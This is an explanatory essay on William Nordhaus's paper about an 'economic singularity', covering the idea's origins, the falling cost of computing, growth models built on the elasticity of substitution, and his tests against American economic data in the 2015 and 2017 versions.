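# William Nordhaus's "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?": its question, its origins and its versions

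## The question, and the idea of a singularity behind it

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, asked whether cheaper computing and better machine intelligence could push economic growth past a threshold after which it keeps accelerating. He borrowed the word "singularity" from computer scientists, who use "technological singularity" for the supposed point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Nordhaus used "economic singularity" for growth that keeps accelerating because information technology replaces other inputs. He circulated the paper in September of that year through the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. Nordhaus (2017) is a revision under the same title, and Nordhaus (2021) is the version published in *American Economic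 Journal: Macroeconomics*. In all three versions, he concluded that the singularity is not near.

Nordhaus had spent most of his career on long-run growth and on the climate. In the mid-1990s he built the first integrated assessment model, a quantitative model of how the world economy and the climate affect each other. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced in *Integrating innovation and climate with economic growth* (2018) that he would share that year's Nobel prize in economics with Paul Romer, who had worked out how economic forces lead firms to produce new ideas.

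Economists who worried about the far future mostly feared that growth would fade. Nordhaus called this view stagnationism and traced it back to Thomas Malthus. Its later forms include the "Limits to Growth" computer models of the 1970s, which produced scenarios of overshoot and decline, and two newer arguments that Nordhaus set out in 2016 in The New York Review of Books. Lawrence Summers blamed weak demand, with too much saving around the world and too little spending. Robert Gordon, whose history of American growth Nordhaus was reviewing, blamed a shortage of great inventions. Gordon argued that electricity and running water could transform daily life only once, and he expected real income per person in the United States to grow by just 0.7 percent a year over the next quarter-century.

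Nordhaus examined the opposite view, which he called accelerationist. Its main supporters were computer scientists, though he noted that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee had proposed a soft version. He wanted tests that people could rerun as new data came in, to see whether the economy was speeding up, slowing down or holding steady. He wrote in 2015 that the paper was "not a tract for or against Singularity".

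### Some economics, by lamplight

The argument needs a little vocabulary, and the price of light, an example Nordhaus uses himself, will do for all of it.

Productivity is output per unit of input. In his review of Gordon, Nordhaus compared two ways to light a space for 50,000 hours. Incandescent bulbs cost about $350, with $50 for the bulbs and $300 for the electricity. A single LED bulb gives the same light for $35. A dollar now buys ten times as much light, so the productivity of lighting has risen tenfold. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (or multifactor productivity) is harder to measure. It is the growth in output left unexplained after economists account for growth in all measured inputs, including machines and education.

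How people respond to cheaper light depends on the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage change in the ratio of the quantities of two goods that people buy, divided by the percentage change in the ratio of their prices, with the sign turned positive. Suppose light becomes ten times cheaper relative to everything else. At an elasticity of one, a household uses ten times as much light relative to its other purchases, and light's share of the budget stays the same. At one half, it uses only about three times as much, and the share shrinks. At two, it uses a hundred times as much, and the share grows. In general, a good that is getting cheaper takes a growing share of spending only when the elasticity is above one.

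Firms face a similar choice. The owner of a car park, for example, can keep it safe with lamps, guards or both. The capital share is the part of income that goes to the owners of capital (here, the lamps) rather than to workers. If bright light can easily replace guards, cheaper lamps will raise the capital share. If a lamp is little use without somebody watching, the lamps' share falls as they get cheaper, and most of the money eventually goes to the guards. Nordhaus asks much the same question about computers in the whole economy.

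### Where the idea came from

Nordhaus traced the word "singularity" to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation about technological progress so rapid that it seemed to be "approaching some essential Singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. People often credit von Neumann with the idea of a singularity of superintelligence, but Nordhaus found no other reference to it. This one is weak evidence, because Ulam's sentence doesn't mention intelligent machines or include any prediction about output or wages. An economist could infer from it at most that past trends might stop being a guide.

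The mechanism came from another mathematician, Irving Good, in 1965. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. In the economy, research would no longer depend on human researchers, who are slow to raise and educate. But Good's argument shows only that the machines could keep improving one another, not how large each improvement would be or how much it would increase the production of food or houses.

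Herbert Simon, a pioneer of computer science and a leading economist, drew a much calmer conclusion that same year. He believed that computers would, "in our time", be able to do anything a man can do, yet he expected automation only to keep raising productivity, without any great acceleration. Nordhaus thought these two beliefs were hard to reconcile, because productivity would probably accelerate a great deal if computers really could do everything people do.

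The roboticist Hans Moravec put dates on the idea in *Mind Children* (1988), one of the books Nordhaus cites for the trends in computing. Moravec estimated the capacity of the human brain at about ten trillion operations a second. He extended the historical fall in computing costs and projected that a supercomputer would match the brain by about 2010 and a personal computer by about 2030. He also expected robots eventually to maintain and reproduce themselves without human help, which would remove the need for human labour in production.

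The best-known modern statement of the idea is a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He also predicted that machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, finally bringing the technological unemployment that people had long feared. Nordhaus did not mention Vinge or cite the essay in the 2015 or 2017 version, so it is background to his paper and not one of its stated sources. Nordhaus compared the Singularity to crossing the event horizon of a black hole, and Vinge had also compared it to a black hole, in print, in 1983.

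Nordhaus took his definition of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom defined it as an intellect that far outstrips the most capable humans at almost everything, including original scientific work, sound judgement and dealing with other people. He argued that it could well arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. The breadth of the definition matters for the economics because a machine that excels only at calculation leaves plenty of work for people, while one that also has wisdom and social skills leaves very little. Nordhaus concluded that once superintelligence arrives, humans become "economically superfluous", meaning that they make no difference to economic performance.

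Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for speech synthesis and machines that read text, addressed the economy most directly. Nordhaus cites two of his books, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and *The Singularity Is Near*. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a critique from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, lays out the reasoning of the second. According to the book, incomes grow mainly because labour productivity grows, and labour productivity grows mainly because technology improves. Humans do AI research, so a machine that could do everything humans do could also improve itself. Technical progress would then speed up, and so would income growth.

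According to FAI, Kurzweil made no growth forecast of his own in that book and only relayed the World Bank's. He had been bolder in a 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, where he wrote that the American economy could safely produce 3.5 percent growth in less than a year, and that the underlying growth rate would keep rising at a "double exponential" pace. FAI checked this against the record from 2002 to 2024 and found that growth exceeded 3.5 percent in only two years: 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and 2021, in the recovery from the pandemic.

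Kurzweil conceded in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s, but he argues that the statistics miss most of the value. The computer he used as a student cost $3.1 million in 1963 and counted for that much in economic activity, whereas a smartphone hundreds of thousands of times more powerful counts for a few hundred dollars. The example of the light bulbs suggests that he is at least partly right. But if the gains from computing mostly stay out of measured output, his theory no longer implies that measured output will grow faster.

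Many enthusiasts expected the Singularity to bring more than growth, including the chance to upload their minds and live almost for ever. IEEE Spectrum had once called it "the rapture of the geeks" for this reason, as the magazine recalled in *Economics Nobel Prize Winner Sees No Singularity on the Horizon* (2018). Nordhaus left these hopes aside and made the narrower complaint that computer scientists' standard discussion of the Singularity contained no explicit economic analysis.

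### The falling cost of computing

The technologists were impressed by evidence on the price of computation, a subject on which Nordhaus was an authority. His *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) had studied it from the age of human calculators onwards. For the Singularity paper, he updated his series on the inflation-adjusted cost of a standard amount of computing power, and reported that this cost had fallen by an average of 53 percent a year since 1940.

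The 53 percent figure makes more sense as the yearly rise in computing power per dollar than as the yearly fall in cost. A cost that fell by 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2014 would end up about 10^24 times lower, but the whole vertical scale of Nordhaus's chart, which starts in the nineteenth century, covers a factor of only 10^16. Growth of 53 percent a year compounds to a factor of roughly 5 × 10^13 over the same period and corresponds to a fall in cost of about 35 percent a year. The published article also supports this reading. Nordhaus (2021) wrote that a 100-million-fold gain in speed from quantum computing would equal about four decades of progress at recent rates. A gain of that size takes 43 years at 53 percent growth, but would take only 24 if costs fell by 53 percent a year. On either reading, few other goods have become cheaper at anything like that pace for so long.

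Nordhaus called this trend the foundation of the accelerationist view. Machines had moved from calculation to search, then to speech recognition and to robotic work on the road and the battlefield, and cheap computing made each step affordable. Some argued that if the trend continued long enough, machines would have the skills and intelligence of the human brain. Nordhaus acknowledged that the speed of individual chips might have begun to grow more slowly, but he judged that parallel computing, cloud services and better software had made up for this in many applications. He was more guarded about projecting the trend indefinitely, and wrote that at some point such projections turn from computer science into "computer science fiction".

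### A forecast about the brain

Nordhaus wrote that one milestone would come when inexpensive computers matched the human brain's computing capacity, which he put at around 10^18 operations a second. In 2015 he wrote that the fastest supercomputer ran at 3.4 × 10^17 operations a second and that this top speed was growing by 82 percent a year. He concluded that supercomputers would reach 10^18 by 2017.

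The starting figure is ten times too high. TOP500 (2015), the standard ranking of supercomputers, listed China's Tianhe-2 in first place at 33.86 petaflops, or 3.4 × 10^16 operations a second. The growth rate is right. The leading machine of June 2007, IBM's BlueGene/L, ran at about 0.28 petaflops, and reaching Tianhe-2's speed in eight years takes growth of 82 percent a year. Nordhaus seems to have slipped by one power of ten, and his date of 2017 follows from the wrong figure. The correct figure gives early 2021.

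In the 2017 revision he replaced the figure with the correct one for 2016, 93 × 10^15, but left the date unchanged. That date doesn't fit the new figure, because at 82 percent growth a year, speed would take four years to rise from that level to 10^18, which points to 2020.

In 2022, the Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee became the first on the list to pass the mark. Nordhaus's printed forecast was therefore about five years early, while his method with the right inputs would have missed by only a year or two. Most of the remaining error comes from the growth rate, which was already dropping when he wrote. In the 2015 list, Tianhe-2 was in first place for the fifth time running, and the combined speed of all 500 machines had risen by only 32 percent in a year. TOP500 (2026) put a new Chinese machine, LineShine, at the top in June 2026 with 2.198 × 10^18 operations a second. The top speed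 had grown by about 46 percent a year since the 2015 list. At the old pace, the leader would have been more than ten times faster than LineShine.

Nordhaus granted that computing speed does not easily translate into human intelligence and called it raw material for scientists to work with. Estimates of the brain's own speed also vary widely. Nordhaus described 10^18 as the upper level, while Moravec's 1988 estimate was 100,000 times lower, and Tianhe-2 had already exceeded that estimate more than three-thousandfold. A supercomputer's measured speed also depends on the test. LineShine's score comes from solving a large system of linear equations. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives its result on a second test, the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark, as 22 petaflops, one percent of that score.

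His milestone also concerned inexpensive computers, which were much further from matching the brain. He estimated that an ordinary desktop computer performed about 10^13 operations a second in 2015. His figure for the brain is 100,000 times higher. If computing power per dollar keeps growing by 53 percent a year, the gap will close in the early 2040s, about 27 years after 2015.

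## How cheap computing could make growth accelerate

Even if an ordinary computer matches the brain in the 2040s, total output won't necessarily grow faster. Nordhaus needed a theory of how cheap computing could speed up growth, and he built it from the work of earlier economists.

### The economists he built on

In his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", John Maynard Keynes predicted that technology and compound interest would make people so rich that their main problem would be how to fill their free time. Nordhaus used the essay as the classic statement of the fear that fast growth ends in satiation, which he dismissed. Almost a century after Keynes wrote, people show no sign of having enough goods or leisure, and Nordhaus's own model puts no limit on how much they want.

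Herbert Simon, who expected computers to match people without much faster growth, reasoned from the cost of making one unit of output. If that unit sells for 1, then under competition

w·a_L + (1 + r)·a_K = 1,

where w is the wage, r is the interest rate, and a_L and a_K are the amounts of labour and capital that the unit requires. An invention reduces one or both of these amounts, so at the old wage and interest rate the unit would cost less than 1. Competition then pushes up wages, interest rates or both until the cost is back at 1. Simon thought that savers would supply plenty of capital at a roughly constant interest rate, while the number of workers would barely respond to pay. He also took capital's share of income to be nearly constant, and concluded that almost all the gains would go to workers. Nordhaus kept the basic set-up, in which labour and capital make a single product, but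 called the constant share a mistake. If capital improves quickly and easily replaces labour, its share rises, and Simon's analysis doesn't cover that case.

Paul Romer treated knowledge as something that the economy produces. In Nordhaus's simplified version, a society spends a fixed fraction of its output on research, and output equals knowledge (A) times labour. With constant labour, knowledge grows according to

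dA/dt = c·A^β.

If β is above one, doubling the resources for research more than doubles the flow of new knowledge, and the growth rate rises without limit. Nordhaus objected that productivity growth had not sped up and that the equation leaves out diminishing returns to research. His own model also contains a produced input that feeds its own growth, but that input is capital rather than knowledge.

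Nordhaus took the idea of the cost disease from William Baumol. A string quartet needs as many musicians as it did in Beethoven's day, yet their pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying such services, the slow-improving sectors take up a growing share of total spending and lower overall growth. Nordhaus accepted this but pointed out that the reverse can also happen. When people respond to falling prices by shifting their spending towards the fast-improving goods, overall growth rises. He called this "Baumol's cost euphoria".

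### Why cheap computing is not enough

Nordhaus's central claim is that rapid progress in computing matters for total growth only if information can readily replace other goods or inputs. Consumers may love their iPhones, he wrote, but they can't eat the electronic output, and production still takes labour, energy and natural resources. If the elasticity of substitution between information and everything else is above one, either in what people buy or in how firms produce, growth will rise, perhaps very fast. If it is below one in both, information's share of spending shrinks until further progress in computing makes no difference to the economy.

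Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) draw a similar lesson from Baumol in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, that whatever is essential and hard to improve may limit growth. For example, Charles Jones, one of the three, notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

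An early reader of the paper raised much the same doubt with Nordhaus, pointing out that machines can fly and do the hardest calculations, yet people are not obsolete. Nordhaus replied that steam and electricity multiplied human work, whereas the Singularity would replace the intelligence behind it. Cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles labour productivity, but going from one pilot to none, as in a drone, makes it infinite. He granted that new tasks keep appearing while machines learn the old ones. He thought machines would catch up only if they became superintelligent and took over the job of automating tasks. Whether that will happen is an engineering question that can't be answered with a growth model.

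The demand-side argument can be illustrated with an economy that makes only information and handicrafts, with productivity growing at rates h1 and h2 respectively. The ratio of information's share of spending to handicrafts' share grows at (σ − 1)(h1 − h2) a year, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. In Nordhaus's example, productivity grows by 10 percent a year in information and not at all in handicrafts, and σ is 1.25, so the ratio rises by 2.5 percent a year. Computers accounted for about 2 percent of consumption in 2000, and at that pace they would take more than 150 years to reach half. Overall growth is the average of the two sectors' rates, weighted by their shares, so it can't exceed 10 percent a year even when information accounts for all spending. From 2017 on, Nordhaus therefore held that only the supply side could produce a true singularity.

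### The supply side, step by step

On the supply side, Nordhaus starts from a standard growth model:

Y = F(AK, L).

Y is output and K is the stock of information capital. A is the productivity of that capital, and L stands for labour, with all other inputs lumped in. The product AK is "effective" capital, so a computer that does twice as much counts twice. A grows at a constant rate h and L at a constant rate n. People save a fixed fraction s of output, and capital wears out at a rate δ, which gives

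dK/dt = sY − δK.

Output growth is then a weighted average of the growth of the two inputs:

g_Y = α(h + g_K) + (1 − α)n.

Here g_K is the growth rate of capital, which equals sY/K − δ. The weight α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises by one percent, and under perfect competition it equals the capital share. Since h, s, δ and n are constant, long-run growth depends on how α changes, and α depends on the elasticity of substitution between effective capital and labour.

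With an elasticity of exactly one (the Cobb-Douglas case), α never changes and growth settles at n + αh/(1 − α). If α is 40 percent, h is 10 percent and the workforce is constant, the economy grows at a steady 6.7 percent a year, which would be extraordinary by historical standards but would not accelerate.

With an elasticity below one, computers accumulate faster than anyone can use them, and α falls towards zero. Output growth falls to n, the growth rate of labour, and output per worker stops rising. In the earlier example, the car park now has enough light, so only more guards will make it safer.

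With an elasticity above one, α rises towards one. Labour hardly matters to output any more, and Y becomes proportional to AK. Output per unit of capital, Y/K, is then proportional to A, so it grows at the rate h. Ignoring depreciation, output growth tends to

g_Y = h + s(Y/K).

The first term is constant, but the second grows at the rate h, so the growth rate itself keeps rising. As a hypothetical example, suppose h is 10 percent, the saving rate is 20 percent, α is already close to one, and yearly output is initially half the capital stock. Output then grows at 20 percent a year at first, 37 percent after ten years, 84 percent after twenty and 211 percent after thirty. The growth rate has no upper bound, but output is finite at every date.

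Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type I" growth explosion and derive the same equation for an economy in which machines do every task. They use "Type II" for a more extreme case, in which output becomes infinite by a definite date. They read Kurzweil as expecting Type I and Vinge as expecting Type II.

Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines, belongs with Type II if each improvement speeds up the next one enough. Aghion and colleagues write it as dA/dt = A^(1+φ), where A is now the machines' intelligence. For any φ above zero, A becomes infinite at time 1/(φ·A₀^φ), where A₀ is its starting level. Romer's equation with β above one has the same form, so its solution also becomes infinite in finite time.

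The acceleration in Nordhaus's model comes entirely from accumulating capital, not from machines improving themselves as in Good's argument. The productivity of computers rises by the same percentage every year, for reasons outside the model. Better computers produce more output, people invest a fixed share of it in more computers, and those computers are better still. Nordhaus can therefore get explosive growth without assuming that research speeds up. But he has to assume that information can replace labour throughout production, which Good's argument doesn't address. As Aghion and colleagues point out, an explosion of machine intelligence might do little for output directly if physical work remained essential, unless the machines also found ways to speed up progress in physical work.

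### How long it takes

The result surprised Nordhaus, so he ran a simulation to check that it was neither a mistake nor a matter for "distant millennia". He held labour constant, let the productivity of capital rise by 10 percent a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Little changes for decades. Growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time the capital share passes 80 percent, and after about 70 years growth exceeds 200 percent, the top of the chart's scale. If effective capital grows more slowly, the same thing happens, but much later.

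A calculation that is not in the paper shows why the wait is so long. With a constant elasticity σ, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share, α/(1 − α), is proportional to effective capital per worker raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. If the capital share has to rise from 40 percent to 80 percent, this ratio has to rise sixfold, from 2/3 to 4. At an elasticity of 1.25, the power is 1/5, so effective capital per worker has to rise 6^5 = 7,776-fold. At an elasticity of 2, the power is 1/2, so it has to rise only 36-fold. The last column below assumes that effective capital per worker grows by a steady 15 percent a year.

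| Elasticity of substitution | Required rise in effective capital per worker | Years at 15 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 2 × 10^16-fold | 269 |
| 1.25 | 7,776-fold | 64 |
| 2 | 36-fold | 26 |

In the full model, capital accumulates faster as the capital share rises, so assuming a steady rate gives only a rough estimate. Still, elasticities of 1.05 and 1.25 are both above one, and the dates they imply for the acceleration in growth differ by about two centuries. We could therefore learn that the elasticity is above one and still know little about when growth would accelerate.

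### What happens to workers

Wages also rise in the simulation, and by year 80 they are growing at 200 percent a year, even as labour's share of income falls towards zero. Nordhaus compared labour's share to crumbs from a cake that has become a mountain range.

In Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), if the number of workers and their own productivity stay the same, the wage is proportional to output raised to the power 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers. When σ is 1.25, that power is 0.8, so a thousandfold rise in output raises wages about 250-fold and reduces labour's share to a quarter of what it was. Workers gain because machines still complement them a little, and there are a great many machines. Wages fail to rise with output only if machines are perfect substitutes for workers.

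In the 1930s, Keynes looked forward to the "euthanasia of the rentier", when capital would be so plentiful that nobody could live off its scarcity. Nordhaus noted that this happens if the elasticity is below one. If it is above one, he wrote in 2017, the result is the "euthanasia of the laboring classes", because all income eventually goes to the owners of capital. Average income would still rise faster and faster, since people own the companies, directly or through governments and other institutions. How equally people would share that income depends on politics, taxes and inheritance.

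In the same passage he wrote that the return on capital and real interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated. That doesn't follow from his equations. When output is proportional to AK, an extra unit of capital yields more every year because A keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek set the interest rate equal to A in this case, so savers would earn a rising return.

The model also treats all workers as alike. Nordhaus tried a variant in which computers are perfect substitutes for unskilled workers and imperfect ones for skilled workers. Unskilled wages then fall in step with the price of computers, while skilled wages rise rapidly. He compared the unskilled to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, people who could add several columns of figures at once and were highly paid for it. Calculating machines ended the demand for their skill after about 1900. But computers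 could instead replace skilled workers, diagnosing patients and teaching classes while people do unskilled work such as plugging in the monitors. Skilled workers would then move into unskilled jobs, and pay would be much more equal.

### What counts as a singularity

Nordhaus used "singularity" in several senses, which don't always coincide. When he described superintelligence, he meant the point at which humans become economically superfluous. In his model, he meant growth rates that rise without bound. When he estimated dates, he meant the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year, a pace at which the economy doubles in under four years. The 20 percent threshold is arbitrary, and Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, sets the threshold for "explosive growth" at 30 percent a year and applies it to the whole world economy.

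Growth can reach 20 percent a year without accelerating. In the Cobb-Douglas case, a capital share of two thirds and 10 percent annual progress in computing give growth of exactly 20 percent a year forever. Unbounded growth also doesn't make people superfluous in every sense. With an elasticity above one, machines could keep the economy going with no workers at all, and losing one percent of the workforce would eventually reduce output by almost zero percent. But as long as people work, the amount an extra worker adds to output rises every year, which is why wages soar.

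### Hanson's response and the physical limits

The economist Robin Hanson responded in 2015 with *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He noted the model's most unusual feature, which is that growth accelerates while the rate of innovation stays constant. In his reading, the evidence contradicted four of Nordhaus's six predictions, and the best estimates put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital below one. Hanson wrote that this was far from the only possible model of a singularity, but that "it sets a good standard for future efforts". He asked whether anyone could find a simple, concrete model that fitted the data better.

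Hanson had worked on such a model himself in a 2001 paper that Nordhaus lists in his references. Trammell and Korinek present a model inspired by it, in which machines that can do any job are possible from the start but cost too much to be worth building. As ordinary capital accumulates, wages rise, and eventually the machines become cheaper than workers. Until then, the elasticity is exactly one and the economy looks normal. Afterwards, capital replaces labour one for one. A model like this could fit decades of unremarkable data and still end in an explosion, which answers Hanson's question but makes the past a poor guide to the future.

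Another objection comes from physics. Every process needs some energy, and the supply of energy, clean water and rare minerals is limited. Nordhaus said that the issue was too deep for his paper, but replied briefly that the inputs needed for each unit of output can in theory shrink as fast as output grows. His evidence came from computing. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, drew about 150 kilowatts, or roughly 55 watts for each operation per second. A modern desktop draws about 75 watts and performs 10^13 operations per second, so energy use per operation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion.

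That is a huge improvement, but it is not enough for unbounded growth. Over the seventy years from ENIAC to the 2017 revision, it averages about 53 percent more computing per watt each year, roughly the rate at which computing power per dollar has grown. In the simulation, output growth passes 53 percent a year before year 80 and keeps climbing. From then on, energy use would rise ever faster even if farming and steelmaking became more efficient as quickly as computers have. For Nordhaus's reply to hold indefinitely, efficiency gains would have to accelerate too, and his example shows only steady progress.

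Trammell and Korinek find that in the model, a fixed supply of natural resources eventually stops growth if other inputs can't easily replace those resources, however good the machines are. They don't expect this soon, because humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. In a milder case, natural resources keep a constant share of income, which they put below 5 percent, and growth settles at the rate of technological progress divided by that share. With a share of 5 percent and technological progress of 1 percent a year, a fully automated economy would reach Nordhaus's threshold of 20 percent annual growth and then stop accelerating.

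## What the economic data showed, and what changed from 2015 to 2021

If information capital is gradually taking over the economy, official statistics should show it. In 2015, Nordhaus set out seven tests for this in the United States, one on what consumers buy and six on how firms produce. Five tests were negative and two were positive.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the American data showed | Result |
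|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods that are getting cheaper | Spending mostly shifted away from them, 1929–2012 | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It averaged 1.3% a year in 1949–2014, with a slight downward trend | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages, faster and faster | Their relative price fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% a year in 2000–12 | Negative |
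| The capital-output ratio rises rapidly | It fell 1.2% a year in the 1990s and 0.2% a year in 2000–12 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Intellectual property, including software, grew from 2.8% of the total in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wage growth speeds up | Real pay rose 2.0% a year in the 1990s and 1.1% a year in 2000–13 | Negative |

### What people buy

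For the demand test, Nordhaus took consumer spending since 1929 in up to 89 categories and checked whether the categories that were getting cheaper took a larger or smaller share of spending. Their share mostly fell. When he pooled the periods, a one percent rise in a category's relative price was associated with a 0.19 percent rise in its share. If only prices affect the shares, that implies an elasticity of substitution of about 0.8. The same calculation for 1990 to 2013 alone gives about 1.2, but that estimate is too imprecise to show that the elasticity was above one.

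In twelve industries with reliable figures, which make up about a third of the economy, shifts in spending reduced consumption growth by only 0.098 percentage points a year. Most of that came from petrol, which people keep buying when its price rises. Without petrol, the reduction was 0.015 percentage points a year.

An average over so many categories can hide an important exception. In 2017, Nordhaus acknowledged that a single sector with rapidly falling prices would be enough for a singularity if it took over all spending. Computers had moved slightly in that direction, as their share grew from 2 percent in 2000 to about 2.6 percent a decade later, almost exactly the increase expected with an elasticity of 1.25. Internet access also gained share, but video and photographic equipment lost share as it became cheaper, so the six information categories he examined showed no consistent pattern.

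### Why 2100

Nordhaus used the rising capital share to estimate when growth would pass 20 percent a year. In his simulation, this happens at about the time the capital share passes 80 percent. The actual share was near 40 percent, and his regression for the whole economy showed it rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. At that pace, the remaining 40 points would take about 85 years, which puts the date at about 2100. He allowed twenty years either way, depending on the period the regression covers, and called the exercise "primitive".

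The starting date is a much greater weakness in the projection than the straight line. In the model, the share follows an S-shaped curve. If effective capital per worker grows steadily, a curve that starts at 40 percent and rises at the same initial pace as the line takes about 91 years to reach 80 percent. But from 1990 onwards, the share rose by only about 0.2 percentage points a year. At that pace, it would take 200 years to reach 80 percent, well outside Nordhaus's margin.

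Nordhaus also doubted that computers caused the rise. His measure of capital income counts all income except pay, so it includes depreciation, mineral royalties and some of what the self-employed earn from their own work. Other economists suspected that housing or mismeasurement explained much of the increase, and he therefore treated his figure as a probable upper bound.

The second positive result implies an even later date. Information-processing equipment and intellectual property together made up 4.6 percent of private capital in 1960, 9.1 percent in 1990 and 10.1 percent in 2012. Nordhaus projected information capital at its average growth rate since 1960 and found that it would not reach 80 percent within a century. Based on these totals, it would reach that level around 2150, but at the slower pace since 1990 it would take more than four centuries. Computers alone fell from 0.7 percent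 of the stock in 1990 to 0.5 percent in 2012. The 80 percent threshold also applies only loosely here, because in the simulation it refers to capital's share of income, not to the composition of the capital stock.

### How much the negative results prove

Growth in the simulation stays almost flat for decades, so flat productivity and wages show that no acceleration has begun but don't rule one out sixty years from now.

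The price of capital goods is more informative. Nordhaus's simulation has all capital improving by 10 percent a year, about as fast as computers were getting cheaper. But the price of private capital as a whole fell by only 0.5 to 1.5 percent a year relative to wages. More than three quarters of that capital consists of houses and other structures, which benefit little from faster chips. The real economy will be very different from the simulated one until information capital is a much larger part of the total.

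The capital-output test has a flaw. Nordhaus expected effective capital to rise faster and faster relative to output, but with a constant elasticity above one, output eventually becomes proportional to effective capital and the ratio levels off. If the elasticity is 1.25 and the capital share starts at 40 percent, the ratio's total rise is less than a hundredfold. A plain count of machines would fall relative to output, because each machine produces more. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of indicators that builds on Nordhaus's, leaves the ratio out because it could move either way. But the official statistics try to adjust capital for quality, and the model implies that the adjusted ratio should rise in the early stages, so its slow fall is still some evidence against a singularity.

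Unlike most of the others, the two positive tests compare sums of money rather than quantities corrected for inflation, so errors in measuring prices hardly affect them. Nordhaus thought they were perhaps the most useful tests.

### A different list in 2017

In January 2017, Nordhaus replaced the working paper with a revision. He renamed the "demand-side Singularity" "growth euphoria", since shifts in spending can't make growth unbounded. He moved the data on capital-goods prices and wages to an appendix and no longer counted them among his tests. He replaced them with the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour and a test for hidden productivity growth.

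Nordhaus judged three of the six tests on the new list negative, one ambiguous and two weakly positive. The score changed only because the list did, since every test that appears in both versions kept its result. He also extended the productivity series back to 1890. Productivity growth rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and was down to 1.0 percent a year in 2000–14. His chart of the capital share ran to 2015 instead of 2013, but the regression figures and the date of 2100 stayed the same.

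### Is the elasticity above one?

Economists had been estimating the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour for more than half a century without agreeing. As Nordhaus recounts, Kenneth Arrow and colleagues mostly found values below one in 1961, and Ernst Berndt estimated about 1.2 in 1976. Robert Chirinko surveyed the literature in 2008 and thought the evidence favoured a value below one. In 2014, Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated 1.25, while Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval found 0.7 for American manufacturing.

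Nordhaus made his own estimates for American business outside farming from 1948 to 2014. He assumed that

α/(1 − α) = c·(b·K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ),

where α is the capital share, K/L is capital per worker, b is the productivity of capital relative to that of labour, and c is a constant. If b never changes, the history of capital per worker and the capital share is enough to estimate σ. If b changes at a steady rate, the equation also needs a time trend.

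| Period | Elasticity without a trend | Elasticity with a trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–2014 | 1.08 | 0.66 |
| 1948–1965 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 1965–2014 | 1.19 | 0.83 |

Both columns come from the same data. The capital share may rise because firms can easily replace workers with the extra capital, or because technology has been changing in capital's favour, and we can't tell which from the shares and quantities alone. Nordhaus concluded that the elasticity of substitution is close to one and that nobody can reliably distinguish it from one.

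Nordhaus's own growth model is a reason to prefer the second column. It assumes that the productivity of capital rises steadily while that of labour does not, so b grows at a constant rate and the equation needs a trend. Every estimate with a trend is below one. The evidence is not decisive, because the errors in successive years are correlated. After correcting for this, Nordhaus got 0.75 for the whole period, with a standard error of 0.13, so a value of one is still just about plausible.

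Suppose the first column is right anyway. If effective capital per worker grows by 15 percent a year, the capital share takes about 170 years to rise from 40 to 80 percent with an elasticity of 1.08, and about 80 years with an elasticity of 1.19.

The theory is about information capital, which might be easier to substitute than capital in general. Nordhaus calculated an elasticity of 1.57 for information-processing equipment over 1929–2015. For 2000–15, however, he got 0.71, and only 0.60 for computers. Software was still above one, at 1.25. Computers kept getting cheaper in those years, but firms didn't buy enough of them to maintain computers' share of the capital stock.

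### Could the statistics be missing the boom?

Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued that the statistics were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus responded in the 2015 version of the paper, in a discussion that followed his tests. In the 2017 version, he made the question of whether the statistics missed productivity growth a separate test.

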